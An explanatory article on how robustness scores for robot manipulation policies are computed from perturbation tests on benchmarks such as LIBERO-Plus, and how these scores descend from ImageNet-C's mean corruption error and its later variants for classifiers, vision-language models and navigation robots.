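# Summary metrics for the robustness of robot manipulation policies, and their origin in image corruption benchmarks

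## Perturbation tests and the table of results behind a robustness score

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Researchers evaluate a policy by counting how often it succeeds at tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Because a robot outside the laboratory will encounter different lighting, different objects and cameras knocked out of place, they also repeat the test with one of these conditions deliberately changed. This produces dozens of success rates for each policy, which researchers usually combine into a single robustness score. Several ways of combining them come from image classification and follow the example of ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of corrupted photographs. Every method discards information, and the choice of method can change which policy ranks first.

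### Policies, episodes and success rates

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations until it outputs motor commands. OpenVLA, an early open-source example, outputs each command as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Newer VLAs mostly predict continuous values for several time steps at once, as Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Success All You Need?*.

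An episode is one attempt at one task. In a simulator, a program checks whether the goal condition holds (the bowl is on the plate) and records only success or failure, so no metric computed from success rates alone can show differences between successful episodes. Higham and colleagues measured such differences on a set of ten tasks with the camera moved. The VLAs π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded almost equally often, in 69.7% and 68.0% of episodes. On the median task, however, the successful episodes of π0.5 took 22.5% longer than its undisturbed ones, compared with 4.2% longer for VLANeXt. In one successful π0.5 episode, the arm dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

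The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of episodes, $n$. If the episodes are independent and the policy succeeds in each with the same probability $s$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For a true rate of 50% and 25 episodes this gives $\sqrt{0.25/25} = 0.10$, or ten percentage points.

| Episodes | Standard error at 50% success | Standard error at 90% success | Approximate 95% interval at 50% |
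|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 6.0 points | ±20 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,550 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | ±2.5 points |

Twenty-five episodes are enough to tell a working policy from a broken one, but not much more. The usual test for one suite of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, is 500 episodes, 50 for each of ten tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), a robustness benchmark built on LIBERO, has 1,550 tasks in which the arm's starting pose is changed. Trials on physical robots are often far smaller. In the cookie-picking test in the supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), every success rate for a given factor and level is a multiple of 20%, which is consistent with five attempts per cell and a standard error of about 22 points.

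When two policies attempt the same tasks, the difference in their success rates depends only on the tasks that just one of them solves, so a paired comparison can be more precise than the two separate standard errors suggest. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on a shared sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one episode per task. In one pair, the new method alone solved 71 camera tasks and its baseline alone solved 9. The gap of 62 tasks is about seven times its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 71 + 9. In another pair, the counts were 31 and 28, and a gap of three tasks is indistinguishable from chance.

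The binomial formula leaves out two further sources of error. First, the 1,550 starting-pose tasks are variants of only 40 LIBERO tasks, and a policy that cannot do the underlying task will tend to fail on all its variants, so there are fewer independent observations than episodes. For this reason, *GenPA* (2026) computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters of tasks 20,000 times. Second, results vary from run to run. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six recent policies over three seeds on unperturbed LIBERO. Their averages fell between 96.52% and 98.10%, and several gaps between neighbouring policies were smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of at least one of the two. Clean success, the rate under unperturbed conditions, now barely separates good policies on this benchmark, which is a large part of why researchers perturb it.

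### The table and its reductions

A factor is one kind of change to the test conditions, such as the camera viewpoint or the lighting. Its severity is the strength at which the testers apply it, usually in numbered levels. For every policy $p$, factor $f$ and severity $v$, the testers measure a success rate $s_{p,f,v}$ over some number of episodes. They also record each policy's clean success rate. Every robustness score summarises this three-way table.

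*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) prints such a table in full, at three severities. Its entries for the VLA GR00T-N1.7 include these:

| Perturbation | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera pose | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 46.0 |
| Noise in the reported gripper pose | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Distractor objects | 72.0 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 77.3 |

The last column, added for this report, is the plain average across severities. It doesn't show how success varies with severity, since a policy that succeeded 46% of the time at all three camera severities would get the same camera entry.

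Getting from the table to one number takes up to three operations. The first is normalising: instead of the raw success rate, one can use the drop from clean success in percentage points, the same drop as a fraction of clean success, or the policy's failure rate divided by that of a fixed reference policy. The severities of each factor then have to be combined, and finally the factors. With $g$ for the normalisation, $u_v$ for the weights on severities and $w_f$ for the weights on factors, a large family of scores has the form

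$$S_p = \sum_f w_f \sum_v u_v \, g(s_{p,f,v}), \qquad \sum_f w_f = \sum_v u_v = 1.$$

Some scores average over severities before dividing, which generally gives a different result from averaging the ratios. Others take the lowest factor score instead of a weighted sum.

### LIBERO-Plus

THE COLOSSEUM and other benchmarks had already perturbed manipulation tasks in simulation, but the six in the LIBERO-Plus paper's comparison each vary at most four of the seven factors that LIBERO-Plus varies. Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus from the 40 LIBERO evaluation tasks, which fall into four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). They generated 500 variants per suite for each factor, or 14,000 candidates. They then ran existing policies on the candidates, removed those that all or a large majority of the policies solved, and balanced the rest across sub-types of each factor, which left 10,030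 tasks.

| Factor | What changes | Tasks kept, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The fixed camera moves back, shifts around the scene or turns slightly | 1,599 |
| Robot | The arm starts with different joint angles | 1,550 |
| Language | A language model rewrites the instruction | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room or the work surface | 1,076 |
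| Noise | Motion, Gaussian, zoom or glass blur, or fog | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects appear, or the target object moves | 1,525 |

The removal was meant to avoid ceiling effects, where tasks are too easy to distinguish between policies. Background and lighting, on which most of the policies did comparatively well, lost more than 40% of their candidate tasks, so they count for less in an average over tasks. The selection did not make every factor harder. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 37.2% on the candidate tasks with a changed starting pose to 31.9% on the final ones, but UniVLA's rose from 59.1% to 69.0% under changed lighting, perhaps because the balancing removed hard sub-types. Because the results of the policies under test influenced which tasks were kept, a LIBERO-Plus success rate depends partly on which policies were around in 2025.

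The main results combine all strengths of a factor into one rate. The benchmark also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four policies solved each one. Fei and colleagues tested ten existing policies, whose clean success ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%, and one of their own. The eight below are enough for the comparisons that follow. The three omitted policies, OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, had totals of 15.6%, 39.0% and 25.0%.

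OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned OpenVLA that predicts continuous actions and takes images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT_w lacks the wrist camera, and OpenVLA-OFT_m is a single policy for all four suites instead of one per suite. RIPT-VLA adds a reinforcement learning stage to OpenVLA-OFT. The closely related π0 and π0-FAST differ mainly in that π0 represents actions as continuous values and π0-FAST represents them as compressed tokens. UniVLA predicts actions in a compact code derived from video. The figures are success rates in per cent.

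| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT_w | OpenVLA-OFT_m | RIPT-VLA | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA | Fei and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4 | 10.4 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 13.8 | 65.1 | 1.8 | 92.8 |
| Robot | 31.9 | 38.7 | 21.7 | 31.2 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 46.2 | 30.3 |
| Language | 79.5 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 69.6 | 85.8 |
| Light | 88.7 | 76.8 | 92.7 | 88.4 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 94.9 |
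| Background | 93.3 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 93.9 |
| Noise | 75.8 | 49.9 | 78.6 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 21.2 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 31.9 | 77.6 |
| Published total | 69.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 53.6 | 61.6 | 42.9 | 79.5 |

These numbers come from the 2025 preprint. The supplement to the 2026 conference version has the same totals, but four cells differ by 0.1 points each: the robot rate of OpenVLA-OFT_w, the layout rate of π0, and the language and light rates of RIPT-VLA. The authors' own policy scores 79.6% in the preprint's text and 79.5% in its table.

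The total is the success rate pooled over all 10,030 tasks, so each factor is weighted by its share of the tasks, which is 10.7% for background and 16.0% for sensor noise. Weighting the seven factor rates by the task counts above reproduces all eight totals to within 0.1 points. The table has no error bars, but the binomial formula gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. OpenVLA-OFT leads RIPT-VLA by 1.2 points overall, a little under two standard errors of the difference if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Its 0.7-point lead on the robot factor is well within sampling error.

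The last column shows OpenVLA-OFT after Fei and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in perturbed scenes. They produced these with the same generator as the test but with different parameters; the camera angles, for instance, were 5° away from those in the test. The demonstrations covered every factor except the robot's starting pose, which largely explains why the policy scored 92.8% on the camera factor and 30.3% on the robot factor. The column therefore reflects training on the test's own kinds of change as much as general robustness.

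### Newer policies on the same benchmark

All eight policies date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the strongest on LIBERO-Plus. They are the running example because one team ran all of them under one protocol and published every factor rate. Figures for newer policies are spread across several papers. *StarVLA-α* (2026) and *JevVLA* (2026) each report results for their own policy, *GenPA* collects published results for VLANeXt and ABot-M0.5, and *GraSLA* (2026) does the same for X-VLA and GR00T-N1.6. The π0.5 column sums Higham and colleagues' per-suite success counts. The pooled row weights each policy's factor rates by the LIBERO-Plus task counts.

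| Factor | π0.5 | VLANeXt | ABot-M0.5 | JevVLA | StarVLA-α (generalist) | X-VLA | GR00T-N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Higham and colleagues | *GenPA* | *GenPA* | *JevVLA* | *StarVLA-α* | *GraSLA* | *GraSLA* |
| Camera | 68.8 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Robot | 79.6 | 65.2 | 87.4 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 87.8 | 40.2 |
| Language | 86.3 | 81.0 | 88.6 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 35.0 |
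| Light | 96.3 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Background | 96.2 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 87.0 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 76.3 |
| Noise | 88.4 | 93.6 | 75.5 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 61.8 | 27.8 |
| Layout | 87.5 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 51.3 |
| Published total | – | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Pooled | 85.2 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

Several policies now reach 50% from a changed starting pose, which no policy in the 2025 table did. Policies can still collapse on a single factor, as X-VLA does on the camera factor. The totals are also not all computed the same way. The StarVLA-α paper reports a total of 79.7, the plain mean of the policy's seven factor rates, in the same table as older totals that are pooled. *REKI* (2026) recomputed the total for ABot-M0.5 from the factor rates because the published one did not match them.

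The largest discrepancy concerns VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues ran it themselves, with two episodes per task for most factors, and it succeeded in 2,037 of 3,198 camera episodes (63.7%), against 90.1% in the table above. Pooled over all factors, its success rate was 76.0%, against 83.7%. Sampling error on the camera factor is about one point, so it cannot explain the 26-point gap. A likelier cause is the choice of checkpoint (the saved state of the trained network). Higham and colleagues deliberately used checkpoints trained on all four suites in a single run, whereas *GenPA* marks joint training for OpenVLA-OFT but not for VLANeXt.

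## How ImageNet-C scores an image classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published the ImageNet-C images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with a scoring method that takes its weights from a reference model's errors. A LIBERO-Plus total instead weights each factor by its share of the test tasks.

### From 75 test sets to one number

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by category, and a classifier has to name each photograph's category. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that corrupt ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has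 five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning.

The basic measurement is the top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice of category is wrong. Let $E_{c,v}^{m}$ be the error of classifier $m$ on corruption $c$ at severity $v$, and $E_{\text{clean}}^{m}$ its error on the original images. To obtain the corruption error (CE), one adds up the five errors and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

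$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{m} = \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5} E_{c,v}^{m}}{\sum_{v=1}^{5} E_{c,v}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{m} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^{m}.$$

The second formula defines the mean corruption error (mCE). Researchers usually give both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. A lower score is better.

A classifier with a low clean error can reach a good mCE even if corruption damages it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative CE, which compares the rises in error above the clean error:

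$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{m} = \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5} \left(E_{c,v}^{m} - E_{\text{clean}}^{m}\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{5} \left(E_{c,v}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is again the mean over the 15 corruptions. The 2019 ImageNet-C paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but its published values fit only the version above. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) writes that version out as an average over severities.

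Suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions, noise and brightness, and a reference model and a classifier A make these errors, in per cent:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, noise | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 400 |
| Reference, brightness | 40 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 250 |
| A, noise | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 320 |
| A, brightness | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 35 | 41 | 150 |

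The CE of classifier A is 320/400 = 80% on noise and 150/250 = 60% on brightness, so its mCE is 70. Subtracting five times each classifier's clean error from its sums gives a relative CE of 220/200 = 110% on noise and 50/50 = 100% on brightness, so the relative mCE is 105. Classifier A makes fewer errors than the reference under both corruptions, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more on average.

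A's error is 67%, 71%, 75%, 89% and 90% of the reference's at the five noise levels. The mean of these ratios is 78%, whereas the CE is 80%. Strong noise contributes more to both sums than weak noise, so it affects the CE more than it affects the mean ratio.

### The reference model as a set of weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. With this division, AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption, and a classifier that makes 10% fewer errors than AlexNet on a corruption scores 90 on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the same reason in the first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), and added in 2019 that "any baseline will do", including one that gets every image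 wrong.

The effect of the division is easier to see after a small rearrangement. Let $\bar{E}_c^{m}$ be the error of classifier $m$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, and let $r$ be the reference model. The factors of 1/5 cancel, so

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{m} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \frac{\bar{E}_c^{m}}{\bar{E}_c^{r}} = \sum_c w_c\,\bar{E}_c^{m}, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{15\,\bar{E}_c^{r}}.$$

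The mCE is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary error rates. Each corruption's weight is inversely proportional to the reference model's error on it, so a point of error counts less on corruptions where the reference model has a higher error rate. If the reference model is always wrong, all the weights are equal and mCE is the plain average error.

For relative mCE, the same algebra applied to the rises in error gives weights proportional to $1/(\bar{E}_c^{r} - E_{\text{clean}}^{r})$. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's average error on every corruption, so one can calculate both sets of weights. Equal weights would be 6.7% per corruption.

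| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | Share of weight in mCE | Share of weight in relative mCE | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 9.1% | 15.7% | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 77 | 132 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 8.0% | 9.7% | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 77 | 111 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 66 | 79 |
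| Glass blur | 82.6 | 6.2% | 5.2% | 89 | 126 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 5.8% | 4.5% | 80 | 104 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 83 | 107 |

In mCE, one point of error on brightness counts as much as 1.6 points on impulse noise. In relative mCE, it counts as much as 3.8 points, because AlexNet's error rises by 13 points under brightness changes and by 48.8 points under impulse noise.

Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change how classifiers rank. Suppose the example also includes a classifier B with an average error of 58% on noise and 35% on brightness, against 64% and 30% for A. With the reference model above, B's CEs are 72.5% and 70%, so its mCE is 71.3, and A ranks first with a lower mCE of 70. With a reference that is always wrong, B ranks first, with a mean error of 46.5% against 47% for A. If one classifier is better on every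 corruption, no choice of reference can reverse the order, because all the weights are positive.

Using AlexNet as the reference does fairly little harm because it gets more than half of the images wrong under every corruption, which keeps the corruptions' weights close together. More accurate references spread the weights out. If ResNet-50, a network from 2015, were the reference, a percentage point of error on brightness would count about 2.4 times as much as one on impulse noise. A reference that is almost perfect on one corruption would let that corruption dominate the score, which is a risk for robot benchmarks with a strong reference policy.

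### ResNet-50 against AlexNet

The scores of real classifiers show how much the choice between mCE and relative mCE matters. Most of the networks below are successively newer designs for the same task, and Hendrycks and Dietterich trained none of them on corrupted images.

| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
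| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet by mCE, which compares error on corrupted images, and slightly worse by relative mCE, which compares the increase over clean error. ResNet-50's error rates, calculated by multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's error rates, average about 61% over the 15 corruptions, compared with 79% for AlexNet. Corruption therefore adds about 37 percentage points to ResNet-50's clean error and 35 to AlexNet's.

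JPEG compression, for example, raises AlexNet's error by 17 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, and ResNet-50's by 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%. This gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132, even though its error on the compressed images is still 14 points lower than AlexNet's.

The two scores can also rank a pair of newer classifiers differently. ResNet-50's mCE is eight points better than that of ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, but its relative mCE is 1.1 points worse. DenseNet-121 does better than ResNet-50 on both scores. Its error is 1.7 points higher on clean images but lower on corrupted ones, so corruption must add fewer errors on average.

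Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the relative scores that robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better clean accuracy. Their table supports this, but relative mCE is biased against accurate classifiers, whose error has more room to rise before it reaches 100%. If a corruption were so strong that both networks failed on every image, ResNet-50's error would rise by 76.1 points and AlexNet's by 56.5, giving ResNet-50 a relative CE of 135 even though it performed as badly as AlexNet. A classifier that is wrong on every image, clean or corrupted, has a relative mCE of 0, the best possible score for a classifier that doesn't improve under corruption. Relative mCE is therefore reliable only when read alongside the clean error. Later work on effective robustness addresses the same problem by comparing a classifier with others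 of equal clean accuracy.

A classifier can do well on both scores, as the ResNeXt networks suggest. Orhan tested versions of ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. One of them had the same architecture as a version trained on ImageNet alone. The extra data lowered its mCE from 66.6 to 51.7 and its relative mCE from 91.1 to 65.6, while its clean accuracy rose by only 2.9 points. The largest model had an mCE of 45.7 and a relative mCE of 61.8.

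### Average case, worst case and frequency

In their formal definition, Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruption robustness of a classifier $m$ as its expected accuracy when a corruption $c$ strikes an image $x$ with true label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)}\big(m(c(x)) = y\big)\right].$$

The expectation weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this average accuracy with adversarial robustness, the accuracy that remains when an attacker adds the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the image, within a fixed size limit. The attacker tailors that change to the classifier, whereas noise, blur and fog occur without an attacker. They point to speech recognition, where researchers had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter because these are so common.

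The published score only partly follows the definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that are common in natural images, but they did not estimate how common each one is. They gave the 15 CEs equal weight, and the five severities too, as if dense fog were as frequent as light mist. Ranking classifiers by mCE is the same as ranking them by expected error if corruptions occur in the proportions in the mCE column above, with brightness changes making up 9.1% of corrupted images and impulse noise 5.6%. No one has argued that corruptions occur in these proportions, and the right proportions depend on the application anyway. A camera in a dim warehouse will produce more sensor noise than one outdoors.

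Because mCE averages over 15 corruptions, it can also change little when a classifier fails completely on one of them. If ResNet-50 misclassified every image with impulse noise, its CE on that corruption would rise from 83 to 108, but its mCE would rise only from 76.7 to 78.4, still well below ResNet-18's 84.7. The same failure on brightness would raise ResNet-50's mCE to about 84.7, level with ResNet-18. The increase depends on AlexNet's error rate on the corruption, which sets its weight, and on how badly the classifier was already doing on it.

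A score based on the worst corruption also depends on the normalisation. ResNet-50's worst corruption is impulse noise by raw error (about 77%), glass blur by CE (89) and elastic distortion by relative CE (146).

### Other lists of corruptions

Leaving a corruption out of the benchmark gives it a weight of zero. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points out that ImageNet-C does not cover all real-world variation. Since ImageNet-C came out, researchers have built other lists of corruptions to see whether the scores carry over.

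The most direct test is by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They created 30 new corruptions and used the internal features of a trained network to measure how different each one was from those in ImageNet-C. The ten most dissimilar became ImageNet-C-bar, with strengths set so that a ResNet-50 with standard training would have about the same error on both benchmarks. They then tested networks trained with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network learns to handle variation. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, AugMix blends several simple transformations, AutoAugment applies combinations found by an automatic search, and ANT adds noise from a second network trained to make the images hard to classify. DeepAugment alters images by changing their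 representation inside a neural network. The figures are average errors, not divided by AlexNet's.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 on the new list. Its advantage over standard training shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the training alterations and the test corruptions, which fits the fact that three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise. They also checked whether the new list is simply harder, and found no consistent decline in five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other causes,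 such as architecture or more data.

Scores on the new list also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, a checkerboard pattern and a type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% for standard training. For this reason, Mintun and colleagues warn against relying on a single benchmark or an aggregate score.

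*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) made the corruptions more realistic. ImageNet-C blurs or fogs the whole image uniformly, whereas the 3D corruptions depend on the distance of each part of the scene, so fog thickens with distance and nearby objects blur more when the camera moves. ImageNet photographs have no depth information, so another network estimates it. The paper kept mCE with AlexNet as the reference. ANT has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on the 3D version. The gain from combining DeepAugment with AugMix is also much smaller there. The methods rank similarly overall on both benchmarks, so the 3D version mainly affects comparisons between methods that were close or that specialise in certain corruptions.

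Kar and colleagues add that their corruptions are not balanced across types, with equal numbers for noise and blur, for example, and they suggest weighting as an improvement. ImageNet-C has the same problem. Its three kinds of noise together make up 20% of mCE, and adding a fourth would have raised that share even though cameras would not produce noise any more often.

Even with a fixed list, mCE values from different papers are not always comparable. The standard ImageNet-C files use light JPEG compression, so an image with Gaussian noise has some compression damage too. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead and note that this can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) observe that research groups had used slightly different pipelines. Fischer and Alemi took their AlexNet errors from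 an earlier paper by Yin and colleagues, and they report the plain average error beside mCE. The plain average is a useful check because using a different set of AlexNet errors changes every mCE but not the average.

### mCE for vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied mCE to vision-language models, the kind of network from which developers build VLAs. The models answered multiple-choice questions about images altered in 49 ways. Of these alterations, 42 had three severities and seven, such as turning the image upside down, were either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The benchmark used 869 questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level knowledge and reasoning. The main comparison covers nine models, and the conference version of the paper has 15, including GPT-5.4-mini.

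The reference for each set of questions is the model with the lowest clean accuracy, by analogy with AlexNet in ImageNet-C. On MMBench this was Gemma-3-12B. The third column below shows each model's clean error divided by Gemma's. A severe drop is a loss of more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy.

| Model (MMBench) | Clean error | Clean error as % of Gemma's | mCE | Largest drop, points | Settings with a severe drop |
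|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 9.3 | 63 | 62.9 | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.8 | 67 | 70.8 | 30.2 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.6 | 79 | 77.5 | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 11.6 | 79 | 78.2 | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 11.5 | 78 | 79.2 | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.9 | 74 | 81.2 | 31.7 | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 13.4 | 91 | 92.0 | 29.4 | 9.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 13.7 | 93 | 98.3 | 30.5 | 9.8% |
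| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 8.3% |

For most models the mCE is within a point or two of the clean-error ratio, so it mainly reflects their accuracy on unaltered images. This is because most of the 133 settings reduce accuracy only slightly. The average drop across all settings is 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, whereas ImageNet-C adds 35 points to AlexNet's error. One exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which has the third-lowest clean error but only the sixth-best mCE, and suffers severe drops in more than 8% of settings.

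The problem is worse on MMMU-Pro, where the models answer only 31% to 42% of the questions correctly. Gemma-3-12B has an mCE of 101.1, close to the 100 of the reference model, Molmo2-8B, but it has a severe drop in 27.1% of the settings, compared with 5.3% for Molmo2-8B. The mCE scores are so close because mCE is a ratio of errors. When a model is wrong two times out of three, losing a tenth of its correct answers raises its error by only about 5%.

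Saxena and colleagues therefore also sort the settings by the size of the drop in accuracy. They call a drop of at most one point benign, one to three points mild, three to ten moderate and more than ten catastrophic. On MMBench, raising the contrast automatically doesn't lower accuracy on average, but turning the image upside down lowers it by 10.3 points and inverting the colours by 10.1, both catastrophic drops. Artificially enlarging the image at the highest setting lowers accuracy even more. The stated severity predicts these tiers poorly, since some changes at the lowest setting lower accuracy more than others do at the highest. Results from a single model can't reliably separate benign from mild drops, because the standard error of an accuracy near 88% on 869 questions is about 1.1 points, though averages over nine models are steadier.

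Fixed thresholds in points also mean different things on the two sets of questions. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the images and 24.4% without them. If it ignored a ruined image, it would lose about seven points, which counts as moderate. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide each drop by the difference between accuracy with and without images. They call the result relative corruption error, but unlike the relative CE of ImageNet-C, it involves no reference model.

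## How corruption scoring reached robot manipulation

ImageNet-C provided programs for corrupting images and a formula for scoring the results. Researchers in driving perception kept the formula but changed the list of corruptions. Researchers working on robots that move through buildings or handle objects borrowed some of the corruptions but reported either plain success rates or a policy's success rate relative to its own rate without corruption.

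### Navigation with a damaged camera image

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated robots in apartments on two tasks. In PointNav, the robot travels to given coordinates, and in ObjectNav, it has to find an object such as a television. Seven corruptions damage the camera image. Spatter, motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise come from the ImageNet-C paper, and the other three are low light, a cracked lens and a narrower field of view. Others affect movement, such as a drift to one side or a motor failure that stops the robot from turning left or right.

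Chattopadhyay and colleagues report two figures for each corruption and do not combine the corruptions into one score. The first is the success rate over about 1,100 episodes. The second, SPL, multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest possible path to the path the robot took. Where a corruption has five severity levels, the main results use only the strongest.

They also ran ResNet-18, the network that processes the robots' camera images, as an ordinary classifier on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The percentages below are for robots without a depth camera.

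| Corruption | Classifier's accuracy | PointNav success | ObjectNav success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 31.1 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 | 6.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 9.0 |

Motion blur greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy but hardly affects the PointNav robot, which also has a position sensor and a compass and probably needs the camera mainly to avoid obstacles. Spatter is the least harmful of the four ImageNet-C corruptions for the classifier and the most harmful for PointNav. The ranking of corruptions by harm differs even between two tasks in the same apartments. Weights based on AlexNet's errors, as in mCE, would therefore be a poor guide to which corruptions are hard for a robot.

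In *RobustNav*, adding a depth camera raised PointNav success under spatter from 33.6% to 98.9%. The benchmark corrupts only the colour image, so this result assumes that the depth camera keeps working. *NavTrust* (2026), a later navigation benchmark, also corrupts the depth readings and varies the instructions.

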